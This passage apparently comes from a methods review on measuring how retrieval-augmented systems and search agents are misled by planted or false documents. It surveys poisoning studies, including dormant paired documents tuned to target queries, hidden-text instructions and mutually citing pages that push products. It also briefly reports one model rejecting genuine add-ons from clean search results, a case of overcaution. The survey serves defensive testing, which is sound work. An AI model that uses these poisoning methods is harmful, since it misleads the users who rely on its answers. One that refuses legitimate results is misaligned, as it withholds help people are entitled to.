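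Some researchers control redundancy, the number of documents that support each correct answer. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) uses 200 questions that each have two correct answers, with exactly one document supporting each answer. When the researchers added as many as three false documents, Llama 3.3 70B's performance with an ordinary prompt fell by 46%. The test is hard by design, because even two false documents outnumber the single document supporting either correct answer.

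*ReliabilityRAG* (2025) reports that most of the documents retrieved from Google Search did not contain the correct answer. Some of its tests replaced these documents with rephrased versions of ones that did. This makes it easier to attribute a loss of accuracy to the attack, but it also gives every question far more correct evidence than the original search supplied. Accuracy under attack would probably be lower with the original results.

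Rephrased copies may also count for less than separate sources. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) gave Llama 3.1 70B one document on each side of a claim and then added more documents on one side. Paraphrases lost influence faster than distinct documents did. Ten rephrased copies of a press release therefore protect less than ten independent reports, even though both count as ten passages.

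### The subject of the corpus and the length of the questions

Corpora also differ in subject, which affects how easily a planted document can stand out. In *Semantic Chameleon*, Thornton (2026) compared 67,941 documents from Security Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site about computer security, with 96,561 Wikipedia articles from the FEVER dataset. The attack planted pairs of documents about security topics, such as bypassing a login system, and a program adjusted their wording to match a target question.

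Thornton counted an attack as successful only if the retriever returned both documents for the target question and they stayed dormant, meaning they appeared for fewer than 30% of a set of harmless questions. The table gives the results of nine trials on each corpus.

| | Security Stack Exchange | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Both documents in the top ten | 4 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Dormant on harmless questions | 6 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
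| Successful by both criteria | 1 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

On Wikipedia, the retriever returned the planted documents every time, but the attack's success rate was 0% because the retriever also returned them for harmless questions. The 0% rate therefore doesn't show that Wikipedia is a safe corpus. An attacker who wants to stay hidden would count retrieval for harmless questions as a failure, but it could reduce accuracy more, since the planted text could affect more answers. This part of the study did not measure answers.

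Thornton's explanation is that security terms are rare in a general encyclopedia, so the planted documents stand out for any question about security. On the security site, the planted documents compete with thousands of real ones that use the same words. This resembles answer redundancy, except that the competing documents only need to be on the same topic.

The evidence is thin. The nine trials cover only three scenarios, and on the security site the retriever returned both documents in every trial of one scenario and in none of another. Thornton repeated the Wikipedia test with 25 attacks and again found 100% retrieval and no dormancy. But this test used a sample of 2,000 documents, about 2% of the corpus, so the planted documents had far fewer competitors. In a larger test on the security site, 3 of 50 attacks met both criteria. If attacks were equally likely to succeed on both corpora,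 all three successes would fall on the security site 29% of the time by chance.

A third test used 156,777 documents from a network security company. None of three attacks written for other corpora appeared in the search results, while all three attacks adapted to this corpus ranked first or second. The company's system also used a different model to turn text into vectors, so the test can't separate the effect of the corpus from that of the retriever.

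The length of the questions can change how often false passages appear. Sung and colleagues repeated their retrieval test on NFCorpus, a medical collection of 3,633 documents. Excluding common words, queries averaged 2.5 usable words on NFCorpus and 8.3 on SciFact. The researchers then planted documents that contained only two randomly chosen words from the query. With a retriever that combined word matching and vectors, at least one of these documents reached the top ten for 85% of the NFCorpus queries and 51% of the SciFact queries. For SciFact queries with at least eight usable words, the figure was 40%.

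The queries differed in length as well as subject, so these results do not show that medical collections are easier to contaminate. Two words made up about 80% of the average NFCorpus query but only 20% of the longer SciFact queries. Query length matters most when the author of the false passages doesn't know the exact query, because a passage on the same topic will match a short query more completely.

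The choice of retrieval measure can also make corpora appear to differ. When the planted documents contained the full query, BM25's nDCG, a ranking score that rewards relevant documents near the top, fell by 61% on SciFact and 41% on NFCorpus. But the share of queries with any relevant document in the top ten fell by about 6 percentage points on both. A reader model that needs only one relevant document might therefore lose a similar amount of accuracy on both, although Sung and colleagues did not test one.

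### What to measure before quoting a drop

Most of what a tester needs to know about a corpus is measurable in the clean condition, before adding any false passages:

1. The number of retrieved passages that support the correct answer to each question, and the rank of the first one.
2. The number of separate sources behind those passages, with copies, paraphrases and passages from the same article counted once.
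3. The number of further correct passages that a search with reworded questions finds.
4. The clean and closed-book accuracy on the same questions.
5. The length and type of the questions.

After contamination, the tester should log both the false passages in the context and the correct ones that remain. Counting false passages instead of false documents would have revealed the extra false text in the COVID news test.

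A text search can do the first count with little effort, but it misses aliases of the answer and includes passages that mention the answer for an unrelated reason, as many do when the answer is a year such as 1945. Zhang and colleagues had a model judge whether each passage supported the answer, and a tester can check a sample of such judgments by hand.

Two corpora with the same average number of correct passages per question can differ greatly in risk. Suppose the average is 17 in both, but in the first corpus every question has 17 correct passages, while in the second, half of the questions have one and half have 33. If each question also has one false passage, the reader that copies at random would answer 5.6% of the questions wrongly in the first corpus and 26.5% in the second. It is therefore better to report how many questions have zero, one, two or more correct passages.

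The tester can then calculate the loss separately for questions with low and high redundancy. In this made-up example, a system's loss rate within each group is the same on both corpora, but the mix of questions differs. Each share is a fraction of the questions the system answered correctly in the clean condition.

| Correct passages retrieved | Loss rate | Share of questions, corpus X | Share of questions, corpus Y |
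|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 50% | 60% | 10% |
| 3 to 9 | 25% | 30% | 30% |
| 10 or more | 10% | 10% | 60% |
| Overall loss rate | | 38.5% | 18.5% |

The system's overall loss rate is twice as high on corpus X as on the other corpus, although it handles questions with the same redundancy equally well on both. Someone with a third corpus could estimate the overall loss by counting the correct passages for each question and applying the group loss rates, provided that the false passages and the rest of the system are similar.

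Questions with many correct passages also tend to be about well-known subjects, so the reader model may be able to answer them from training. Splitting each group by whether the model answered correctly in the closed-book condition removes part of this effect. To isolate the effect of redundancy, the tester can replace a random selection of the correct passages for these questions with on-topic filler and measure the loss of accuracy again with the same false passages.

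## How the retriever and the reader change the result

Two systems can lose the same amount of accuracy on the same contaminated corpus and questions for different reasons. One system's retriever may often return false passages, though its reader rarely repeats their claims. The other's retriever may rarely return false passages, but its reader repeats the claims in nearly all of them. A tester can't tell from the loss alone whether to replace the retriever or the reader.

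### Exposure and adoption

*Exposure* is the share of questions for which at least one false passage reaches the reader. *Adoption* is the share of those questions on which the reader gives the planted answer. False passages also cause other errors, for example by displacing a true passage, so the link between exposure and lost accuracy is the net loss per exposed question:

absolute drop = exposure × net loss per exposed question

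The formula assumes accuracy stays the same on questions where no false passage reached the reader. In this made-up example, a system with retriever 1 and reader 1 loses 12 points of accuracy, and so does a system with retriever 2 and reader 2.

| | Reader 1 (loses 20 of 100 exposed questions) | Reader 2 (loses 50 of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Retriever 1 (60% exposure) | 12 points | 30 points |
| Retriever 2 (24% exposure) | 4.8 points | 12 points |

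Swapping one component at a time shows that retriever 2 and reader 1 are the better components, although neither original system used both. To fill in such a table, the tester runs each retriever on the clean and the contaminated corpus, saves the retrieved passages in rank order, and gives the same lists to both readers. The measured drops may differ from these products because a reader can lose more accuracy on one retriever's passages than on another's.

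### BM25 and ColBERT with the same reader

Pan and colleagues tested the effect of the retriever by giving the DeBERTa-V3 reader five passages from either BM25 or ColBERT-V2. With the human-written false passages, the system with ColBERT-V2 lost twice as much accuracy as the one with BM25 but still answered slightly more questions correctly (59.02% against 58.16%).

Their suggested explanation is that a more accurate retriever also finds more false passages, but the exposure figures do not support this very well. In the table, exposure means that the top five passages included one with a fabricated answer to the question. The other columns give changes from the clean corpus, in percentage points.

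| False passages | Exposure, BM25 | Exposure, ColBERT | True passage in top five, BM25 | True passage in top five, ColBERT | Exact match, BM25 | Exact match, ColBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 44.6% | 43.7% | −1.8 | −4.5 | −4.1 | −8.5 |
| Regenerated phrases | 46.5% | 48.0% | −26.5 | −32.9 | −11.4 | −18.4 |
| Regenerated names | 48.8% | 50.0% | −27.1 | −36.1 | −13.6 | −21.1 |
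| All of the above | 53.5% | 55.1% | −30.4 | −37.7 | −14.2 | −22.1 |
| Aimed at the test questions | 72.9% | 74.6% | −30.3 | −40.3 | −32.8 | −38.6 |

Exposure never differed by more than two points between the retrievers, but the false passages pushed out the true one more often with ColBERT on every corpus. With the human-written passages, the reader lost about 9 correct answers per 100 exposed questions with BM25 and 19 with ColBERT. The net loss per exposed question therefore depends on both the reader and what else the retriever returns.

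Under heavier pollution, the order of the two systems reversed on the three corpora with untargeted machine-made passages, where BM25 ended 1.7 to 2.7 points ahead. This lead is probably real, because with roughly 10,000 questions the margin of error for such a difference is about 1.3 points, even if the runs are treated as independent. ColBERT's lead of 0.9 points with the human-written passages and BM25's lead of 0.6 points with the targeted ones are both within that margin.

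The experiment doesn't show that dense retrievers are more fragile in general. Pan and colleagues had fine-tuned ColBERT to match SQuAD questions with their Wikipedia passages, and the false passages were edited copies of similar passages. BM25 had no such training. In the GPT-3.5 pollution study, the dense retriever returned false passages for more questions than BM25 did on Wikipedia, but for far fewer on COVID news.

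A retriever can also use information other than the text. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, tested a re-ranker that combines a document's relevance with its date. Each set of candidates contained one current document and two outdated ones. With accurate dates, the re-ranker reduced the share of correct answers that outdated evidence overturned. The reduction was 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points across two readers and two subjects. It was small without dates, and wrong dates could favour the outdated documents. A test of such a retriever has to give the false passages realistic dates, or the result will mostly reflect the date labels.

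### The number of passages

Reading more passages increases the chance of finding false evidence as well as the truth. Pan and colleagues' figures for BM25 show that the balance between the two depends on which kind of passage ranks higher.

| False passages | True passage ranked first | True passage in top five | False answer ranked first | False answer in top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 47% | 74% | 7% | 45% |
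| Aimed at the test questions | 15% | 46% | 47% | 73% |

With the human-written passages, retrieving five passages instead of one multiplied exposure by six and raised the chance of seeing the true passage by about half. With the targeted passages, it raised exposure by about half and tripled the chance of seeing the true passage. A longer list is therefore more likely to help when false passages occupy the top ranks. These figures cover only retrieval, and the effect on accuracy also depends on how the reader handles conflicting passages.

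The effect of false passages also depends on how their number per question compares with k. Five planted passages can fill every place when k is 5, leaving the reader with no true evidence, but they can fill only half the places when k is 10. Systems that normally read different numbers of passages are worth testing both at their own settings and at a shared one.

### Five readers on one index

RAGStress, which Yang and colleagues released in October 2026, holds retrieval nearly constant and varies the reader. Its 700 questions come from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. In each filtered condition, the retriever can return only one version of the document about each question. If that version is false, the reader receives it without a true version. Differences between readers therefore reflect how often they adopt the false claim, not how often they are shown it.

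The table gives accuracy in per cent. Factual corruption replaces the stated answer with a wrong option. Contradiction keeps the correct answer but adds a claim that another option is right. Both columns show averages across three levels of severity. The mixed index contains every version of every document.

| Reader | Closed-book | Clean | Factual corruption | Contradiction | Mixed index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
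| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6 | 99.7 | 74.7 | 89.2 | 95.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.7 | 99.4 | 52.2 | 51.0 | 82.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.1 | 99.9 | 50.4 | 65.0 | 91.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.1 | 100.0 | 29.9 | 42.1 | 81.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.3 | 98.6 | 27.2 | 31.7 | 74.7 |

With clean documents, all five readers score within 1.4 points of each other, so a clean test doesn't show how differently they handle corrupted ones. Under factual corruption, Opus keeps about 75% accuracy and Qwen about 30%, although Qwen scored higher than Opus closed-book.

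DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason before answering, beats Sonnet by 9 points on the mixed index and also does much better on contradictions. Under factual corruption, it scores 2 points lower than Sonnet, a difference within the margin of error. R1 therefore has an advantage when the documents contain both the right and wrong answers, but not when they contain only the wrong one.

This also explains why scores on the mixed index are so high. About 79% of the retrieved documents were altered, but a quarter of the altered versions contain only typos, another quarter contain harmless filler, and the contradictory ones still name the correct option. If the retriever returned each kind of altered document equally often, about 80% of the documents the reader received would name the correct option. A score of 95% on this index therefore does not show that a reader can answer accurately when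 79% of its evidence is false.

The design also limits what the scores mean, because each clean document repeats a test question and then names the correct option. A reader can therefore score almost 100% by copying a letter, which is much easier than finding an answer in an ordinary article.

Guessing makes the low scores ambiguous. A reader that guesses scores 25%, while one that always copies the planted option scores zero. Llama's 27% could mean that it guessed on nearly every question, or that it repeated the planted answer on most questions and answered the rest correctly. The target-answer rate would distinguish these cases, but the benchmark reports only accuracy.

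Claude 3 Haiku wrote all the documents, and two of the readers are also Claude models. A preference for text from their own model family would have made these two more likely to follow the false documents, so it can't easily explain Opus's lead. Part of the lead could come from how the models were run, because the Claude models used a service that combines retrieval and answering, while Qwen received its passages in a separate step. Opus and Sonnet both used the combined service, so the 22-point gap between them is better evidence of a difference between readers.

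Opus 4.6 surprisingly scored eight points below the older Sonnet 4 on the closed-book test, which may reflect a scoring error. The scoring program took the first letter from A to D in each reply as the answer, so unless it accepted only letters that stood alone, it would have read a reply beginning "Based on" as B. The evidence that Qwen is more accurate than Opus without documents is therefore weaker than the evidence that Qwen follows false documents more often.

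### Memorised answers

A reader can look robust because it has memorised the answers to the test. Suppose two readers follow the same rule: they give half of the answers they have memorised, and repeat the false passage's answer to every other question. A reader that has memorised 80% of the answers will give the planted answer to 60% of the questions. One that has memorised 20% will give it to 90%, only because it has memorised fewer answers.

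RAGStress contains a possible example. Llama's accuracy fell by 71 points under factual corruption, the largest drop of any reader. But it had answered only 42% of the questions correctly closed-book, and its score under corruption was 64% of its closed-book score. The same ratio was 95% for Opus, 65% for R1, 60% for Sonnet and 36% for Qwen. By this rough measure, Llama is in the middle of the group. The ratio compares totals, so it can't show whether a reader got the same questions right both times, and guessing probably inflates it for Llama.

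The usual remedy is to count only the questions that each reader answered correctly closed-book, but some of those answers are lucky guesses, especially in multiple-choice tests. *MisleadQA* tested this on 200 questions with six open-weight models. More than a third of the answers that were correct once failed a stricter check, which required the model to answer correctly with the options in three different orders. A false passage led the models to the planted answer 71% of the time on questions they had answered correctly once, compared with 55% on questions that passed the stricter check.

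Models also keep some known answers more often than others when the evidence contradicts them. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, asked five models 450 questions about facts such as who directed a film. The questions were divided into three groups by how often people view the subject's Wikipedia page. Each model answered first, then saw one sentence with a wrong answer and answered again. GPT-5.5 repeated the wrong answer on 95% of the questions about the least-viewed subjects and 71% of those about the most-viewed. For Llama 4 Maverick, the rates were 85% and 54%. Part of the gap must come from obscure questions that the models couldn't answer before seeing the sentence. Whatever the cause, a question set about famous subjects will make most readers look more robust.

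Testers can avoid memorised answers by asking about events after the model's training, as Lai and Huang did, or about invented facts, as Li and colleagues did. With either method, a reader that sees only one false passage has no good reason to reject it, because its training didn't cover the answer. The 92% adoption rate that Lai and Huang found for GPT-5.1 on later events is therefore a poor measure of how easily the model is misled. Tests on new or invented facts should include at least one true passage, so that the reader can compare it with the false ones.

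Questions about new events also stop being a useful test once models train on those events. Comparing several models therefore requires events after the latest of their training cutoffs. Questions about invented facts stay usable longer, but the reader can't use general knowledge to detect that a figure is far too large, as it sometimes can with the dose of a real drug.

Using a model as the judge can also cause scoring errors. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) examines how model judges grade answers when the reference answer conflicts with what they learned in training. A judge trained before an event may well mark an up-to-date answer as wrong, so testers should separately check a sample of its labels on questions about recent events.

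### Readers that ignore correct evidence

A reader can reach an adoption rate of zero by ignoring every passage. It would then also ignore corrections, and retrieval would be useless. A fair test therefore needs two rates:

- **Adoption**: of the questions answered correctly closed-book, the share on which the reader gives the planted answer after seeing a false passage.
- **Uptake**: of the questions answered wrongly closed-book, the share that the reader answers correctly after seeing a true passage.

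A good reader has high uptake and low adoption. A reader that follows all the evidence scores 100% on both measures, and one that ignores all of it scores 0% on both.

Uptake is high for most readers in recent tests. The RAGStress totals imply that clean documents corrected at least 95% of every reader's closed-book errors. In *MisleadQA*, correct passages fixed at least 97% of such errors on average, while false passages led the models to the planted answer on 75% of the questions they had answered correctly closed-book. Ahmed and colleagues measured an uptake of 97% to 100% with current medical guidance, but they instructed the models to follow the document. All these tests make uptake easy, because a short passage states the answer directly and nothing contradicts it.

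*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that models were hardest to persuade with a passage when the fact changes over time or is disputed. This is unfortunate, since changing facts are a main reason to use retrieval. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect when he measured change by the number of edits to a subject's entry in the database Wikidata. But most of his questions were about stable facts, such as a film's director, for which the number of edits is a poor guide to whether the answer has changed.

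A model can also have a low adoption rate because it keeps its earlier answers whether or not they are correct. In Jeripity Venkata's test with prior answers, DeepSeek V3 followed the false sentence only 53% of the time, the lowest rate of the five models. It had answered 40% of the questions correctly, so many of the answers it kept were wrong. In a version where the prompt only reminded the model of its earlier answer, DeepSeek followed the sentence on 82% of the questions it had missed and 78% of those it had answered correctly, a difference that could be chance. Llama 4 Maverick was more selective, with rates of 83% and 57%.

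Ahmed and colleagues test for both faults with the same document. They took 50 pieces of guidance that official sources had later replaced and asked each question twice, once with a date when the guidance was still valid and once with a date after it had changed. They then subtracted the share of answers that matched the old guidance at the later date from the share at the earlier date. A reader that always follows the document scores zero, and so does one that always ignores it.

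When the text gave only dates, Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.14 and Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.12, out of 1. When the text also said when the guidance stopped applying, they scored 0.94 and 1.00. The two smaller models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, reached only 0.18 and 0.30. So the large models could apply a stated rule about validity but seldom worked it out from the dates. A tester without such dated documents can pair a true and a false version of each passage and compare how often the reader follows each.

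### Prompts

Changing the prompt can turn a reader that follows any evidence it is given into one that ignores its evidence. Jeripity Venkata showed the models a single false sentence with three kinds of prompt. The table gives the share of answers that followed the sentence. The results without an instruction cover 450 questions, and the others cover 100.

| Reader | No instruction | Use only the document | Use your own knowledge, the document may contain errors |
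|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 100% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 100% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 100% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 100% | 71% |

The prompt even changes how the readers rank, so a comparison under one prompt may not hold under another. Llama followed the false sentence least often without an instruction, but about eight times as often as GPT-5.5 with the warning.

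The rates under the warning are low, but Jeripity Venkata didn't test the warning with true documents. GPT-5.5 answered only 62% of the 450 questions correctly without a document. If it always relied on its own knowledge, as instructed, its accuracy would stay near 62% however good the documents were.

*MisleadQA* tests a stricter prompt on both kinds of evidence. The prompt tells the reader to answer only from passages that apply to the question, not to correct them with outside knowledge, and to abstain if no passage applies or if the applicable ones conflict. The dataset also includes true passages about the wrong year, place or entity, such as a state's minimum wage in 2016 when the question asks about 2015. The table shows averages over the six models. Every row except the first covers only questions that a model could answer closed-book.

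| Passages shown | Reply | Ordinary prompt | Strict prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 98.7% | 91.3% |
| False | Planted answer | 75.4% | 69.4% |
| True, but about something else | Correct | 56.8% | 7.0% |
| True, but about something else | Wrong answer from the passage | 29.3% | 15.1% |
| True, but about something else | Abstains | 12.2% | 77.9% |
| Correct and false together | Abstains | 1.7% | 44.5% |

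When the passages were about something else, the strict prompt cut misled answers from 29.3% to 15.1%, but it also removed most of the correct ones. It hardly helped against a lone false passage, because that passage appears to apply to the question and the prompt doesn't let the reader correct it. When the only passage was correct, the prompt lowered accuracy by seven points. Reporting only the fall in misled answers would make the prompt look like a clear improvement.

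Readers differ in how often they abstain when told to do so if the evidence is inadequate. In *Toward Robust RALMs* (2024), Park and Lee told models to reply "unanswerable" if the retrieved documents did not contain the answer. On Natural Questions, the 7-billion-parameter Gemma did so for 52% of the unanswerable questions, but also for 29% of the answerable ones. Llama 2 of the same size did so for 3% and 0.7%, respectively. A test that used only bad evidence would make Gemma look far safer than Llama 2, because it would miss Gemma's abstentions on answerable questions.

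Warnings can also backfire, as the cautious prompt did in Dahal and Xiong's study. Instructions to trust the documents have more predictable effects. In Ahmed and colleagues' test on medical questions, when the models received no such instruction, an outdated document overturned 30% of Llama 3.1 8B's correct answers and 37% of Qwen2.5-7B's. Telling the models to follow the document if it conflicted with their prior knowledge raised these rates to 66% and 75%.

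A tester should run every reader with both a neutral prompt and the real system's prompt, and give it true and false passages under each. If a new prompt lowers the reader's use of true and false passages by similar amounts, it has made the reader less responsive to evidence in general without making it better at telling true from false.

### Results for frontier models

Even the strongest models may be misled by false claims despite answering ordinary questions accurately. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries (2026)* reports that frontier chatbots answered well-formed questions about recent news with over 90% accuracy. When the questions contained a false detail, such as the wrong person or date, the gap between the best of four models, Grok 4, and the worst, GPT-5, grew from 8 to 51 percentage points. The false details were in the questions rather than in retrieved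 passages, so this result shows a related weakness but doesn't measure how often models adopt false claims from retrieved evidence.

Results for recent models given false or outdated passages vary widely with the material. Ahmed and colleagues found that a single outdated document overturned 74 of the 83 medical answers that GPT-5.5 had given correctly (89%). The rates were similar for Llama 3.1 70B (91%) and Qwen2.5-72B (85%) under the instruction to follow the document. By contrast, Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 adopted the planted answer on only 21% of the medical exam questions it knew, even though they told it to treat the documents as the primary source of truth.

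The newer model may be more robust, but differences between the tests could produce much of this gap. Exam questions mostly cover settled knowledge, while Ahmed and colleagues chose guidance that had changed, so their outdated documents gave advice that had once been official. An older answer may also appear many times in a model's training data. To separate the effect of the model from that of the test material, someone would have to run both models on both sets of questions with the same prompt.

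Published tests also lag behind the models in use. *MisleadQA* used GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to check its questions in October 2026, but the readers it evaluated were open-weight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The newest Claude model in RAGStress is Opus 4.6, from February 2026. The five readers there differed by up to 47.5 points under factual corruption, so a tester can't assume that a newer model will resemble any of them and has to run the comparison again.

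## Testing systems that search the web for themselves

A *search agent* is a model that writes its own queries, opens some of the pages it gets back and decides whether to search again. In the tests so far, the tester could mostly treat the retriever and the reader as separate parts, but with an agent, the reader's decisions determine what the retriever returns next.

### What changes when the model does the searching

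When a system runs its own searches, the tester can no longer set the share of its context that is false. Suppose a search tool returns ten pages per query, and three pages in the first response are false. If an agent answers after that search, 30% of the pages it has seen are false. If another agent in the same test runs four more searches and finds only genuine pages, its share is 3 out of 50, or 6%.

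The lower share of false evidence may result from the agent's resistance rather than cause it, because an agent that doubts a claim may search further, which reduces that share. The tester should therefore compare results across the assigned conditions, as in a dose study, and report the share the agent received as an outcome.

On the live web, the clean condition varies over time because pages and rankings change from day to day and providers update their models. A clean run in March and a contaminated run in April differ in more than the false page, so the tester should alternate the two conditions over the same hours and save every page.

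Agents also vary more from run to run than a single-pass reader, since one different query can lead to different pages. *RE-Searcher* (2025) ran several agents twice on the same questions. With Qwen2.5, about as many questions were answered correctly in only one run as in both. If the two numbers are equal, an agent gets a third of the questions it first answered correctly wrong on the second run, even without false evidence. A second clean run therefore matters even more for agents.

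### What to log

For every question, the tester should save:

- **Queries**, in order, including those written after a false page appeared.
- **Pages returned**, with their ranks and summaries, since an agent can take a claim from a search summary without opening the page.
- **Pages opened**, with the text that the agent received.
- **Pages cited**, both false and genuine.
- **The final answer**, and whether the agent stopped by choice or ran out of budget.

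Exposure then has several stages, and testers can use the log to see how far a false claim got. *DRNOISE* shows why this is useful. Each of its 100 tasks has two sets of records from which an agent can work out the answer, but only the false document states an answer directly. The table compares one run of GPT-5.4 in each condition.

| | Clean | With one false document |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 81 | 12 |
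| Runs that retrieved at least one true record | 100 | 100 |
| Runs that retrieved a complete set of records | 45 | 16 |
| Average number of searches | 7.1 | 4.5 |

The agent found some true evidence every time but stopped searching sooner when a document contained a ready answer. Stopping early probably causes much of the problem, because when the researchers gave GPT-5.4 all the records directly, it answered 100 tasks correctly without the false document and 91 with it. An agent with an incomplete set of records may still have had enough evidence to answer, though, since at least 36 of the correct answers given without the false document came from such runs.

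### Frozen, recorded and live tests

| Design | What the tester controls | What is realistic | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen corpus with a search tool | Every page and the ranking method | The agent chooses its queries and when to stop | The variety of real pages and rankings |
| False results inserted into recorded live results | The false pages and their positions | The other pages come from a real search engine | Whether a real engine would return the false pages |
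| Observation of the live web | The questions and the time | The whole system | A clean condition, so causes are uncertain |

A frozen corpus gives the best evidence of cause, because the tester can run the same test with and without one page. In *DRNOISE*, the four models that were highly accurate without the false document lost between 66 and 88 percentage points of accuracy when it was added. Gemini 3.5 Flash fell from 96.3% to 26.0%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash from 88.7% to 1.0%. GPT-5.4 also lost 48 points in a different agent framework, so the effect doesn't depend on one framework.

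These drops are so large partly because the false answer is much easier to find than the true one. Replacing one set of records with a report that stated the correct answer raised GPT-5.4's contaminated score from 12 to 63. A general instruction to verify evidence raised the score only to 28. Prompts that told the agent to check summaries against records raised it to 64 and 67, but the researchers wrote those prompts knowing what the false documents looked like.

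In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) tested agents on a frozen, invented web of 15,476 articles on 77 sites. When they put one false article at the top of the agent's first search results, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%. The agents could make up to 100 rounds of tool calls but rarely searched more when sources conflicted. The invented web already contained misinformation, and 43% of its sites had low credibility by design, so the 65.1% does not measure accuracy on clean evidence. The drop measures the effect of one more false article in the most prominent position.

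### SearchGEO

Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, used recorded search results. Their benchmark, SearchGEO, is named after generative engine optimisation (GEO), the practice of writing web pages so that AI systems will use them in answers. The benchmark has 44 questions, divided equally between health, finance, law and consumer IT. Thirteen models answered each question once with unaltered Google results and six times with manipulated ones, for a total of 308 cases per model.

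The agent's first search always returned the recorded results for the main question, with one or three of the ten replaced by false entries. Similar follow-up queries also drew on the recorded results, while queries on other topics went to live Google, where the researchers had planted nothing.

The main metric, attack success, is the share of manipulated cases in which the final answer recommended the planted product or service. The table shows averages over the 13 models for the five kinds of manipulated content, one of which has two versions.

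| Manipulated content | False results out of ten | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text, written as instructions | 1 | 0.3% |
| Hidden text, written as factual claims | 1 | 2.4% |
| A search summary that doesn't match its page | 1 | 1.2% |
| A page that imitates an authority | 1 | 14.2% |
| Pages that seem to agree independently | 3 | 24.8% |
| Pages that cite one another and a supposed authority | 3 | 37.2% |

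The last two kinds also used more false pages, which explains part of their success. With Gemini 3 Flash, one false page succeeded 39% of the time, while two that seemed to agree independently succeeded 55% of the time and three succeeded 77% of the time. Repeating a single source made little difference.

Attack success rates ranged from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5.4-mini, at 0.8%, failed in only two of 264 manipulated cases, so the test can't separate it from Sonnet. Agents that searched more were not consistently safer. GPT-5.4-mini averaged 1.4 searches per question and Gemini 3 Flash averaged 2.7. DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 4.9, and attacks on it succeeded 9.1% of the time. Averaged over the six manipulated conditions, attacks succeeded in 22% of consumer IT cases and 19% of legal cases, but only 7% of health cases and 5% of finance cases.

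All of these rates concern recommendations. SearchGEO's closest measure to factual accuracy is its output shift score. A model judge compares the answer with a reference answer and rates from 0 to 1 how far the answer has moved towards the attacker's aim. This score doesn't measure how many answers were correct, so SearchGEO gives no accuracy drop to compare with the one in *DRNOISE*.

The shift score can still detect influence that attack success misses. Of the 2,973 manipulated cases without a planted recommendation, 183 (6%) moved at least 0.3 towards the attacker's aim compared with the clean run. The share was 15.0% for pages that cited one another and 2.5% to 2.7% for hidden text and mismatched summaries. These last two methods almost never worked and on average moved answers slightly away from the attacker's aim, so shifts of this size in a few per cent of cases may be ordinary variation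 between runs.

For a third metric, a judge rates the answer's credibility without being told about the attack. Answers that made the planted recommendation averaged 0.39 out of 1, compared with 0.79 for the others, so the successful attacks often left visible signs.

A low attack success rate can also come from excessive suspicion. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues asked two models to recommend add-ons for OpenClaw, a real agent program. When the search results were unaltered, Sonnet 4.6 rejected OpenClaw or its add-ons in eight of ten cases, and GPT-5.4-mini did so in none. When the search results were false, Sonnet accepted none of the invented add-ons and GPT-5.4-mini accepted all ten.

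SearchGEO and *DRNOISE* both tested DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash. In *DRNOISE*, DeepSeek gave the planted answer on 98% of the tasks it had solved in the clean condition, and Gemini on 73%. Their attack success rates in SearchGEO were 20% and 26%. Recommending an unknown brand when most of the results are genuine, as in SearchGEO, is a very different error from accepting a ready-made answer to a hard question, as in *DRNOISE*, so neither rate measures how easily a model is misled in general.

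*SafeSearch* mixes different kinds of failure. Its 300 cases cover five risk categories, including misinformation and hidden instructions, and it reports attack success as high as 90.5% for GPT-4.1-mini. A single rate over such categories can't be used as a measure of lost accuracy. *Lazy Grounding* (2026) gives agents only true evidence, but about a slightly different question, and they often give that question's answer to the one they were asked.

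### Comparing agents that search different amounts

An agent that searches 20 times has more chances to find both the truth and the false pages than one that searches twice, but it also costs more to run. To compare the two fairly, evaluators should either give both the same budget or report cost along with accuracy.

Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026), in *DeepStress*, measured both. They replaced the search engine with a language model that wrote one document per query, and they set how often documents looked trustworthy, were relevant and were factually correct. Twelve systems answered 400 questions with at most 100 tool calls each. The cost of a run, in units of one generated token, was

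cost = generated tokens + 0.25 × input tokens + 500 × searches

The table shows GPT-5-mini at three levels of reasoning effort. Each figure averages three tests that separately degraded trustworthiness, relevance and factual accuracy, so the losses don't come only from false evidence.

| Reasoning effort | All documents good: cost, correct | Half good: cost, correct | None good: cost, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
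| Low | 1,700, 71% | 2,100, 63% | 3,000, 41% |
| Medium | 8,900, 81% | 14,100, 76% | 26,400, 43% |
| High | 34,300, 63% | 41,900, 51% | 55,600, 27% |

Moving from low to medium effort raised accuracy by ten points for about five times the cost with good documents, but by two points for about nine times the cost with degraded ones. High effort was the least accurate in both conditions, mainly because of the cap of 100 calls. Even with good documents, 32% of high-effort runs used all their calls before answering. A shared cap can therefore make a thorough agent look inaccurate, so evaluators should report how many runs reached it.

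A generous cap, however, doesn't make an agent use the whole budget. In *DRNOISE*, GPT-5.4 could run up to 100 iterations but stopped after 4.5 searches on average. In *DeepStress*, by contrast, worse documents nearly doubled the average cost. One likely reason for the difference is that unhelpful results keep an agent searching, while a direct false answer lets it stop.

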